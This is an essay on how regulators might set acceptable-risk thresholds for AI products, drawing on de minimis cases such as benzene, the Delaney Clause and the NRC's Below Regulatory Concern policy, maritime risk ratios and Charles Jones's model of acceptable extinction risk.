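The main argument for ignoring very small risks is that a regulator has limited staff and money, and whatever it spends on a trivial danger it can't spend on a serious one. A review also costs the product's maker money and keeps customers waiting. In *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment*, Ricci, Cox and Baram argue that a rational way of setting cut-offs would make regulation more consistent and effective, but they want agencies to consider the risk to the whole population as well as to each person.

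Another argument starts from risks that nobody can avoid. People in Denver receive 60 to 70 millirem a year more natural radiation than people in Washington, and this difference apparently doesn't affect where they choose to live. The NRC made this comparison in the Federal Register (1990) and concluded that the public commonly accepts differences of 5 to 10 millirem. *Science and Its Limits* describes a suggestion to ignore doses below the standard deviation of the natural background, which is about 20 millirem.

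But people in Denver may not know about the extra radiation, or may think the mountains are worth it, and in neither case have they agreed to let a company add more. Some natural risks are also far from trivial. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Martin Peterson gave the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) discusses Peterson's paper at length.

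The best-known cut-off, a risk of one in a million, has no deep basis. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute suggested treating a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million as virtually safe, a figure they chose arbitrarily. The FDA proposed the same figure in 1973 for traces of animal drugs in meat, then settled on one in a million in 1977.

People also apply the one-in-a-million figure differently. The FDA's figure covers a lifetime, whereas HSE puts the top of its broadly acceptable region at one in a million a year, which is about 70 times as much over a lifetime. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) lists many American cut-offs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers tighter limits on a cancer-causing air pollutant when the most exposed person's lifetime risk exceeds one in a million. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does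 not regulate a workplace carcinogen if the risk over a working life is substantially below 1 in 1,000. OSHA could therefore ignore a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the level at which the EPA considers acting.

### Benzene and significant risk

In 1978 OSHA cut the legal limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. As a policy, it assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and set the limit as low as the industry could manage. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, said that a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk, and that OSHA had to show such a risk was more likely than not before it could regulate. Chief Justice Burger added that the agency had authority to ignore de minimis, or trivial, risks.

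Stevens set no numerical threshold, but he gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly "could not be considered significant", but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

However, the water example gives the risk from one drink, while the petrol example gives the risk from a habit. Someone who drank five glasses a day for 70 years would take the one-in-a-billion risk about 128,000 times, for a total risk of roughly 1 in 8,000. If all 227 million Americans alive in 1980 drank that much, the water would kill about 400 of them a year.

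The benzene risk may not have been small. An industry witness estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that gives each worker a risk of death of up to 1 in 2,000, half the level in the petrol example. The Court ruled only that OSHA had failed to make the required finding that the risk was significant, and did not decide whether it was. OSHA adopted the same limit again in 1987, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk.

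Stevens's test depends on the size of the risk, not on how useful benzene is. It also puts the burden of proof on the regulator. For AI products, whose risks are hard to estimate, that burden could matter more than the cut-off, because a regulator without good data could not act even if the true risk were large.

### Colours with little risk and little value

Seven years later, judges agreed that two cosmetic dyes posed a trivial risk but still refused to exempt them from the Delaney Clause. This part of the Color Additive Amendments of 1960 forbids the FDA to approve any colouring it finds to cause cancer in people or animals. The dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, caused cancer in laboratory animals, but government scientists put users' lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one.

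The FDA approved both in 1986, claiming an inherent power to exempt lifetime risks below one in a million. Cooper, the agency's chief counsel in the late 1970s, describes in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* how it had gradually become more confident in using risk estimates.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit assumed the estimates were right. For comparison, it mentioned that eating one peanut every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of liver cancer, because of the mould toxins the FDA permits in peanuts. But it held, "with some reluctance", that Congress had left no room for an exemption.

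The judges then asked why Congress might have wanted such a rigid rule. Two possible reasons were alarm about cancer and legislators' belief that colourings had little value. Delaney had told a hearing that some food additives were useful but that colourings had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". Representative Sullivan said that if bright lipstick shades could not be made safely, "we prefer to do without". The judges thought that Congress may therefore have expected the public to lose almost nothing from an overprotective rule.

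On this reading, the Delaney Clause is an extreme case of a limit that depends on the use, allowing no cancer risk because the benefit of colouring is close to zero. But the judges offered this only as a possible explanation, and they also found evidence against it. The same law let the FDA approve safe amounts of colourings that were harmful in other ways, so Congress must have thought colour was worth something. Colours also help patients tell their pills apart.

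The judges noted that a company barred from using a dye with a 1-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to a toxic one with a 1-in-10-million risk of some other harm, which the law would allow. They also noted that the exemption had saved the FDA no effort, because the agency could call the risks trivial only after animal tests and a full risk assessment. A cut-off saves effort only if someone can tell which risks fall below it without doing that much work.

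Congress has not repealed the clause for colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism behind those cancers does not occur in humans.

### Below regulatory concern

The NRC tried to set its cut-offs in advance. Under its "Below Regulatory Concern" policy of July 1990, it planned to exempt slightly radioactive waste, recycled materials, cleaned-up sites and consumer products from some or all controls. The average dose to the most exposed group had to be below 10 millirem a year, or 1 millirem for products that would spread widely. The collective dose, which is everyone's doses added together, had to be below 1,000 person-rem a year. (A rem is 1,000 millirem.)

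The NRC assumed one fatal cancer for every 2,000 person-rem, so the collective limit allowed each exempt practice to cause about half a death a year. A product that gave each user 1 millirem would reach the limit at one million users, so the same personal dose could qualify automatically for an exemption in a niche product but not in a popular one. The NRC could still exempt a practice that exceeded the limit after looking at it more closely.

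The policy had a large gap, however. Applicants could exclude anyone who received less than 0.1 millirem a year from the total, because the NRC thought the risk from such doses was too uncertain to be worth adding up. If a product gave slightly less than that to all 250 million Americans, the official total would be zero, even though the excluded doses would come to almost 25,000 person-rem, or about 12 deaths, a year.

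James Curtiss, one of the commissioners, wanted a collective limit of 100 person-rem. He calculated that fifteen exempt practices at the higher limit would cause between 5 and 10 deaths or other serious health effects a year. The chairman, Kenneth Carr, cited United Nations scientists who thought that a few hundred person-rem would most likely cause no deaths. This is true of a single practice but misleading for many. If each practice causes half a death a year on average, the chance that nobody will die in a given year is about 61% for one practice and about 1 in 1,800 for fifteen.

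Public concern ended the policy before the NRC could put it into effect. Some states also objected because they wanted to set their own waste standards. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Withdraws Below Regulatory Concern Policy Statements* (1993), the agency suspended the policy in July 1991 and sought a consensus, but gave up that December because it could not get all the affected groups to take part. Congress revoked the policy in 1992. These events did not show that the dose limits were wrong, but they fit a warning in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* that public acceptance may be the critical constraint on de minimis rules. The NRC kept its power to exempt products and went back to its older criteria, which take usefulness into account.

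### Three objections to any cut-off

One philosophical objection to ignoring small risks is that a risk's size depends on how someone describes it. If each user of a chatbot has 1,000 conversations a year and a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death from them, the risk per conversation is one in a billion, the same as for Justice Stevens's glass of water. The NRC tried to prevent such splitting by defining each practice broadly and assessing its effects together. That is a good answer as long as the regulator chooses the unit, such as one person's use over a year, before seeing the estimates.

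Lundgren and Stefánsson raise a deeper problem. Suppose a risk is small enough to ignore in one town, and every town in a large country ignores it. Someone in the country is then almost certain to die, and that is too serious to ignore. So the decision should cover the whole population, including people exposed later and the other risks that regulators will allow in the meantime. But nobody can predict all that, and an agency that tried would lose the savings that made a cut-off attractive.

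But regulators can do better than the towns without a perfect forecast. They can multiply the risk per user by the expected number of users and revise the answer as that number grows. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers knows roughly how many users it has, but adding up the risks from every AI product on the market is much harder. Mumpower (1986) recommends judging a cut-off by all the risks that would accumulate from using it over time, not by how reasonable it looks in a single case.

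This accumulation is an objection, and Derek Parfit gave the best-known versions of it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes the pain of a thousand victims imperceptibly worse, and together they cause agony. In another, nuclear engineers ignore any one-in-a-million daily chance that a component will fail and cause a catastrophe. With enough components and reactors, a catastrophe soon happens.

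The engineers are the closer parallel for fatal risks, because a product with a tiny risk of death kills a few of its users and leaves the rest unharmed, rather than harming all of them imperceptibly. The torturers fit other effects of AI better, such as many apps that each make children slightly less able to concentrate.

The remaining objection is that a cut-off based on each person's risk can exclude vast but unlikely harms. Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-10-million chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. Each person's yearly risk is only 1 in 100 million, so the system would fall below a cut-off of 1 in a million. But multiplying probability by severity gives an average of 80 deaths a year, which is much harder to dismiss.

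Some decision theorists argue that people should ignore very small probabilities, since otherwise far-fetched possibilities would dominate their decisions. They point to the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The average prize is infinite, so someone who counted every possibility would pay any price to play. Lundgren and Stefánsson set this argument aside, partly because infinite games have little practical relevance. But Adler points out that an analyst can't consider every possible model of how a chemical causes cancer and has to leave out the least likely ones. Some cut-off is therefore unavoidable, but it can be far below one in a million when the possible harm is enormous.

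Martin Smith, another philosopher, would ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than those that are sufficiently improbable. A particular ticket winning a large lottery is improbable but not abnormal, because it needs no special explanation. On his view, a death from a product with a known failure rate might therefore still count. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reply that the view still treats two options as equally good when one is worse only in an outcome that the rule ignores. In their earlier paper, they imagined a risk analyst comparing paints for a playground. If one paint carries a tiny extra risk and the paints are otherwise the same, the analyst should obviously choose the other. The example counts against a rule that small risks count for nothing, but not against a regulator merely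 declining to intervene, since the playground's owner can still buy the safer paint.

Adler concludes that perfectly rational and well-motivated officials would have little reason to use cut-offs. Real officials have limited time, so some cut-offs may be justified as rules of thumb, but he thinks nobody has worked out how to tell the good ones from the bad.

### A billion users

Suppose an AI assistant with a billion users exposes each of them to a one-in-a-million risk of death each year. A user could sensibly ignore a risk that small, but the assistant would kill about 1,000 people a year. Those deaths wouldn't be trivial even if nobody noticed them among the roughly 8 million people in any billion who die each year anyway. Whether anyone can detect a harm depends on how common that harm already is, as well as on its size.

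At HSE's 2001 figure of about £1m for each death avoided, the risk to one user is valued at about £1 a year, and few people would spend an hour worrying about that. The risk to a billion users is valued at £1bn a year, so a £10m review by the regulator would pay for itself if it had even a modest chance of making the assistant safer. With only 10,000 users, the same risk would be valued at £10,000 a year, probably less than the cost of the review. The argument from limited attention therefore supports a cut-off for total harm much better than a cut-off for individual risk.

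A regulator could use both. Let r be the yearly risk to each user, N the number of users and H the most deaths a year that the regulator will ignore. A product is exempt only if r is no higher than one in a million and

r × N ≤ H.

If H is one death a year, the results are as follows.

| Users | Deaths a year at a risk of 1 in a million | Highest individual risk that is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in a million |
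| 1 million | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 100 million | 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

The assistant now exceeds the limit by a factor of 1,000. Its maker might try to regain the exemption by splitting the assistant into 1,000 apps with a million users each. Each app would be allowed one death a year, so together they could still cause 1,000. The regulator would have to count apps together when they share a model and a purpose, much as the NRC planned to stop companies from dividing up radioactive material to avoid its controls.

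A cap on total harm is unfair to popular products if exceeding it means a ban. A thousand small companies with the same risk per user, and as many users in total, would cause as many deaths as one large company. And an AI that reads medical scans for a billion people might prevent far more deaths than it causes. So exceeding the cap should only end a product's exemption from full review. The review would count the product's benefits, so the scan reader might pass while a novelty app that caused as many deaths failed.

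It would also be hard to prove that a risk was low enough. If nobody dies in n user-years of testing, a developer can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. Ruling out a risk above one in a million therefore takes about three million user-years without a death. Because of this difficulty, some writers would exempt a small risk only if the evidence behind the estimate was strong. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) discusses a defence by Aven and Seif, who call the principle "meaningful and useful" in practice. Better evidence would make an exemption safer, but it wouldn't stop many well-understood small risks from adding up.

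### Should a frivolous use be exempt?

In 1990, Carr and Curtiss disagreed about the NRC's decision not to ask whether an exempt practice brought society a net benefit. Carr defended the decision, arguing that such judgements were outside the agency's expertise and would look like the commissioners' personal preferences. He wanted customers, suppliers and people living near contaminated sites to make them instead. There is also little point in sparing the regulator from studying a tiny risk if it must then study the value of the product, such as a toy.

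Curtiss wanted the NRC to keep the right to refuse an exemption "regardless of risk". He pointed out that the agency already judged social value in many of its decisions. His position follows the principle of justification in radiation protection. Arthur Flemming, the US health secretary, had made a similar argument to Congress about colourings in 1960. He said people were already exposed to some carcinogens they couldn't avoid, so it was all the more important not to add others deliberately. The NRC later used unavoidable risks to argue the opposite.

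Flemming's argument is stronger when there are many frivolous products. If 500 novelty apps each cause one death a year, all of them can pass the test in the table and together kill 500 people for very little benefit. A regulator could cap their combined risk, which would require it to decide what counts as a novelty but not to grade each app. Otherwise Carr has the better case, because misjudging whether a truly tiny risk is worth taking does little damage either way.

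Children's products are a harder case. The NRC said that it might refuse to exempt products used mainly by children, because of their risk rather than their value. Curtiss objected that the NRC could then reject a radioactive dummy for babies and approve a product for the general public that exposed more children. The same could happen if a regulator exempted general chatbots, which many children also use, but not talking toys. A child who lost a filtered toy might turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, just as a lipstick maker might replace a banned dye with a more dangerous one.

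## How steeply should acceptable risk rise with benefit?

A regulator that lets more useful products carry more risk has to decide how much more. The NRC allows a smoke detector five times the dose of a luminous gadget, but the same reasoning could have supported a factor of two or fifty. Researchers have looked for the right slope in accident records and surveys but have not found a reliable figure. Theory is more helpful. If benefit and harm are in the same units, permitted risk should rise at most in proportion to benefit, and it should probably level off where the benefit is greater wealth.

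### What accident records suggest

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* to use history to work out how steeply acceptable risk should rise with benefit. He assumed that society had already found, through trial and error, acceptable balances between the benefits of technologies and the deaths they cause. This method is known as revealed preferences, because it infers what people want from what they have done. Starr also had to assume that these balances would last long enough to guide later decisions.

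He estimated each activity's risk of death per hour and its yearly benefit in dollars to the average person involved. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as skiing, by what people spent on them, and that of involuntary ones, such as electric power, by how much they contributed to people's income. Accepted risk seemed to rise with roughly the third power of benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit had about eight times the risk. People also seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones.

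Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's data and got different slopes. Part of Starr's evidence that acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit was that accident rates in mining rose with roughly the third power of the hourly wage. But only a small part of a miner's wage pays for the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as basic pay, the accident rate rose in proportion to the remainder.

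A made-up example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose one mine pays $2.50 an hour and a more dangerous one, with four times as many accidents, pays $4. The second wage is 1.6 times the first, and the cube of 1.6 is about 4, so accidents rise roughly with the cube of total wages. After subtracting $2 from each wage, the extra pay for danger is $0.50 and $2, so accidents rise in direct proportion to the extra pay. Even that proportional relationship is doubtful, because large coal mines generally paid more than small ones and had fewer accidents.

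Otway and Cohen then fitted curves to Starr's wider set of activities. For voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary ones, it rose with about the sixth power, but that curve rested on only three points, which were cars, airlines and electricity. Starr had also included natural hazards, but without assigning them any benefit. The two curves crossed, so the gap between them depended on the level of benefit. Otway and Cohen called any single figure for that gap speculative.

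The measurements of benefit were just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the output of the whole electricity, gas and sanitary services sector came to only about $100 per person. They didn't say which figure was right, but under a cube law, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of a thousand.

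Treating the record as a set of choices is also a problem, because people may not have known the risks and other things changed at the same time. Starr noted that more Americans travelled by car as driving became safer, and he thought the level at which the risk settled was probably a true social judgement. But car travel grew about sevenfold while disposable income grew about fourfold, so many people may just have become able to afford a car. Starr attached caveats to his results, and Otway and Cohen were mainly worried that other people were quoting the neat formulas without those caveats.

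Regulators still use a looser version of Starr's approach. Koessler and colleagues mention that HSE looked at the risks people accept in common activities like driving, and that the NRC compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. These comparisons can show whether a proposed limit is far out of line with other risks, but not how fast the limit should rise with benefit. AI products also haven't been in wide use long enough to have much of a record of their own.

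### What surveys suggest

Another approach is to ask people what risks they would accept. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and the level of risk that would be acceptable for each. The participants thought most existing risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance.

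The risks participants perceived had little systematic relationship to the benefits, but the risks they were willing to accept did rise with benefit. So there is some public support in principle for limits that depend on use, at least among this small and unrepresentative group.

A regulator would have trouble basing a limit on such ratings, because people don't judge risk and benefit separately. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk*, found that the riskier people rate an activity, the less beneficial they tend to rate it. This pattern was linked to whether they liked the activity overall. In reality, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together. Very beneficial activities can be safe or dangerous, but activities with high risk and little benefit are unlikely to survive, because people usually ban them.

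*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested whether feelings cause people to rate riskier things as less beneficial. If people rely on a general feeling of liking or disliking, they should rely on it more when they have little time to think. The researchers asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference was much larger for some items. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation across students was −0.71 under time pressure and close to zero without it.

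In a second experiment, 213 students in Oregon read short passages about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, as expected. But their rating of its benefit also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the passage gave no information about benefits.

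The passages changed the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the researchers had predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. Even so, the effect is common enough to make risk and benefit ratings from the same people a poor basis for a use-dependent limit. Someone who loves a talking toy may overrate its benefit, which would loosen the limit, and underrate its risk, which would make the toy seem further below the limit. Someone who dislikes AI may underrate the benefit and overrate the risk. A regulator could reduce the problem by getting its estimates of risk and benefit from different people.

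Surveys about AI show that people distinguish sharply between uses. In September 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported that most Americans were open to AI having a role in forecasting the weather and developing medicines, but most wanted it to have no role in matchmaking or giving religious advice.

This ordering roughly matches the idea that a medical system should be allowed more risk than a novelty. But Pew asked about AI's role, and someone can object to an AI matchmaker without thinking it dangerous, for example because they think matchmaking should be left to people. The answers don't measure how many extra injuries people would accept from a medical system. People may also react differently to two AI products with the same risk. According to HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005), which advises British officials, people tend to worry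 more about a risk when it is unfamiliar, when its causes are unclear, or when its effects seem to fall unfairly.

### Why a steep rule goes wrong

Suppose a regulator accepts a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death from a product of modest benefit, and wants to set limits for products with 10 or 100 times the benefit. Those limits would differ greatly depending on which slope from the accident data the regulator used.

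| Risk rises with | Limit at 10 times the benefit | Limit at 100 times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (a constant ratio) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Benefit to the power of 1.8 | About 1 in 16,000 | About 1 in 250 |
| The cube of benefit | 1 in 1,000 | Certain death |
| The sixth power of benefit | Certain death | – |

The steep rules permit too much risk even before they reach certain death. Suppose a regulator considers a medical AI barely acceptable if it saves ten lives a year and causes one death. For a system that saves 100 lives a year, a constant ratio would permit 10 deaths, while a cube law would permit 1,000, ten times as many as the system saves. Any rule steeper than a constant ratio will eventually approve products that do more harm than good, as long as benefit and harm are measured in the same units. Starr's cube law could still describe how people have behaved,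 but it can't be a good rule for what to permit.

ALARP also produces a constant ratio of acceptable risk to benefit if withdrawing the application counts as a safety measure. A regulator might prefer acceptable risk to rise more slowly than benefit, for instance to protect individuals from large risks regardless of what others gain. It is hard to see why it should rise faster. A regulator that chooses a constant ratio must still decide how much benefit outweighs one death.

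### How maritime regulators borrowed a ratio from aviation

The shipping industry has tried to answer that question with numbers. In 2000, Norway proposed a method to the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. Explicit risk estimates were still new to the agency when Skjong and Eknes wrote about risk criteria for ships in *Societal risk and societal benefits* (2002). *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015) explains Norway's method and updates it for the European Maritime Safety Agency.

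The principle is that ships contributing more to the economy may impose more risk on the people aboard as a group. To find the ratio, Norway used aviation, which has high safety standards and reports its accidents openly. It divided deaths in aircraft accidents worldwide between 1990 and 1994 by airlines' passenger revenue, which gave 5.1 deaths per $1 billion. Past ferry accidents were a poor guide because one rare disaster can dominate the average.

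Norway then applied the ratio to a typical ferry with 1,700 passengers and $14m a year in ticket sales. Multiplying 5.1 deaths per $1 billion by $14m gives about 0.07 deaths a year, or one every 14 years on average. A separate calculation for the crew, based on deaths at work across the Norwegian and American economies, gave nearly the same limit.

An average of one death every 14 years could mean many small accidents or one sinking in several thousand years, so the method also spreads the total over accidents of different sizes. Let F(N) be the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The method makes frequency fall in proportion to the number of deaths:

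F(N) = A / N.

Adding up F(N) for every N from 1 to the number of people aboard gives the average number of deaths a year. For 1,700 people the sum is about 8 × A, so A must be about 0.07 / 8, or roughly 0.01. Norway treated ten times the resulting frequencies as intolerable and a tenth of them as negligible. Risks in between had to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). On a ship of this size, an accident that kills 100 or more people is therefore intolerable if it would happen more than once in 1,000 years.

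Spouge and Skjong repeated the calculation with figures for 2012, when 414 people died in aircraft accidents. The ratio fell to 0.73 deaths per $1 billion, about a seventh of its original value, because flying had become safer and airlines were earning far more. But their estimate of a ferry's yearly ticket revenue per passenger place was about $50,000, against about $8,200 in the original calculation. The higher revenue nearly offset the lower ratio, so the average number of deaths allowed per passenger place fell by only about an eighth.

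Basing the limit on revenue, as the original method does, has a weakness. If a ferry company doubled its fares and kept its passengers, it would be allowed to cause twice as many deaths, although nobody aboard would be better off. Spouge and Skjong partly avoid this problem by suggesting a limit based on the number of passengers, as a convenient indicator of a ship's economic value. A ferry for 2,000 people would then be allowed twice the expected deaths of a ferry for 1,000, which leaves the risk to each passenger about the same. In this form the rule mostly adjusts for size, and doesn't let a ferry that carries islanders to hospital expose each passenger to more danger than a ship that takes people on holiday.

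The choice of aviation is also open to question. The ratio is based on how many people happened to die, and nobody had decided that this number was acceptable. It also varies a lot from year to year, since deaths were much lower in 2013 than in 2012 and much higher in 2014. Spouge and Skjong intend the resulting limits as guidelines for where safety measures are likely to be worth their cost, which is a more modest use than deciding whether a ship may sail.

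### Why revenue is a bad measure for AI

At 0.73 deaths per $1 billion of revenue, an AI company with yearly revenue of $10 billion would be allowed to cause about seven deaths a year. A free service that read chest scans in poor countries would be allowed none, however many cancers it caught, because it would have no revenue. If lonely users paid $1 billion a year for a companion app, it would be allowed 0.73 deaths a year.

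Koessler and colleagues similarly object that many of AI's benefits to society, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never appear in a company's revenue. If an AI system helps to find a new antibiotic, most of the gain goes to patients, and little may reach the company that trained the model. Revenue can also overstate the benefit. It includes money that customers would otherwise have spent on an equally good rival, and money from people who use a product compulsively and wish they didn't.

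Ferries and airlines suit the method better because both sell journeys, and their customers bear most of the risk. The ticket price gives some indication of what a journey is worth to those customers. AI products have little in common with one another, and some of the people they endanger never use them. A constant ratio for AI would therefore need a better measure of benefit, and any large error in that measure would carry over directly to the risk limit.

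Stepped limits are less sensitive to such errors. A regulator could sort uses into a few classes and give each class one limit, as the NRC did with its two dose levels. Suppose one team of analysts values a scan reader at £50m a year and another at £500m. Under a constant ratio, their limits would differ by a factor of ten. With steps, both teams might put the scan reader in the top class and so give it the same limit.

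With stepped limits, the acceptable risk jumps at each boundary between classes, which gives companies a reason to dispute their product's class. A regulator also has to decide how far apart to set the limits. It could space them evenly, or make each step smaller than the one before so that the limit levels off at the top.

### A curve that levels off

The strongest argument for letting acceptable risk level off as benefit grows comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for AI that made everyone far richer. He finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

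Economists use "utility" for how good life is at a given level of consumption, meaning what a person spends on goods and services. An extra pound adds more to a poor person's utility than to a rich person's, and the number γ (gamma) measures how much more. Doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of an extra pound to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. When γ is above 1, utility never rises beyond a fixed maximum, however much people consume.

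Jones also needs the value of a year of life (v here), which he measures in years of consumption. American estimates put the value of preventing the death of a 40-year-old at around $10m. Spread over 40 more years of life, that is $250,000 a year. The average American consumes $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

The ceiling on acceptable risk follows in a few steps. Count today's consumption as 1 and the utility of being dead as 0. For γ above 1, Jones uses the standard formula

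u(c) = M − c^(1−γ) / (γ − 1),

where c is consumption and M is the maximum utility. As c grows without limit, the last term shrinks to nothing and utility approaches M. Today, with c equal to 1, utility is M − 1/(γ − 1). An extra unit of consumption is worth exactly 1 at that point, so today's utility is also equal to v. The maximum is therefore

M = v + 1/(γ − 1).

Now suppose AI offers unlimited wealth for ever but has a probability p of killing everyone immediately. The gamble is worth taking only if (1 − p) × M is at least v, and rearranging gives

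p ≤ 1 / (1 + v(γ − 1)).

With v at 6 and γ at 2, the ceiling on acceptable risk is 1/7, or about 14%. Life today has a utility of 6 and life with unlimited wealth has a utility of 7, so a one-in-seven chance of losing everything cancels the gain. With γ at 3, the ceiling is 1/13, or about 8%.

The same formula gives the maximum acceptable risk for each smaller gain. The table assumes that the gain is permanent and that nobody would get richer without AI.

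| Consumption multiplied by | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| No limit | Anything short of certainty | 14% | 8% |

For a 10% gain, γ hardly matters, and the risk limit is close to the 1.7% that a constant ratio would give (10% divided by 6). When γ is 2 or 3, a tenfold gain takes the limit most of the way to its ceiling, and a hundredfold gain adds almost nothing. A constant ratio is a reasonable approximation for products that make people slightly better off, such as toys, ferries and most software. It fails for AI that would transform the whole economy, because it would keep raising the permitted risk long after extra wealth had stopped doing people much good.

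Jones's own figures are lower for γ of 2 or 3 because he allows for ordinary economic growth. If consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, people would become rich anyway, and AI would mainly make that happen sooner. With a yearly death rate of 1% and a further 1% discount on the future, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for unlimited wealth falls from 14% to 7.1% when γ is 2, and from 8% to 2.6% when γ is 3. If AI raised growth to 10% a year instead of delivering unlimited wealth at once, the highest acceptable risk would be 4.9% and 1.9% for the same two values of γ.

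In a simpler version of the model, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. As people get richer, v rises and they have more to lose, so society should stop when v reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10 here. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones describes these yearly risks as "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is.

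### Why longer lives raise the ceiling

The ceiling on acceptable risk applies when the benefit is greater wealth. An AI that made people live longer could justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. The benefit and the harm can also both be measured in years of life.

Jones considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Adding this to 10% growth raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3. Most of the increase comes from the longer lives. In the model, the value of the future is yearly utility divided by the sum of the death rate and the discount rate. Halving the death rate reduces that sum from 2% to 1.5%, making the future a third more valuable, which alone would justify a 25% risk.

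It makes sense to treat medical AI differently from entertainment because a regulator can compare the lives a scan reader saves with the lives lost to its errors without first deciding what a life is worth in money. Weighing the fun of a talking toy against a risk to life does require that decision, and a child who already has plenty of toys probably gains less from one more. Safer alternatives still matter, because if another scan reader catches as many cancers and does less harm, the lives saved by the first don't justify its extra harm.

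### Objections to the ceiling

14% is the chance of extinction at which the gamble stops being better than having no AI at all. That doesn't make it an acceptable risk, because other options may be better than both. Jones notes that it may be best to delay while safety research reduces the risk, and to do this sort of calculation only once the risk can fall no further. Tom Houlden explored pauses in an extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and said that some pauses were optimal in a corrected version.

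The result also depends on the value of γ. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no maximum, and the model implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that much of the economic literature uses values above 1. But economists fit the utility curve to ordinary incomes, so extending it to unlimited wealth goes far beyond the evidence. The estimate of v has a similar weakness, because it comes from what people will give up to avoid small risks of their own death and may be a poor guide to the value of preventing everyone's death.

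Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, since it would also end everything that later generations might have done. If AI only brings wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, which approaches zero as the discount on the future does. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk, to about 90% with very little discounting. A result that can range from almost nothing to 90% is too unstable to use for setting a limit, although the reason for levelling off doesn't depend on any one figure.

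People who agreed about the model would still disagree about the gamble, because poorer people have more to gain from wealth and, as measured by v, less to lose. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and a ceiling of 29%, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and a ceiling of 7%.

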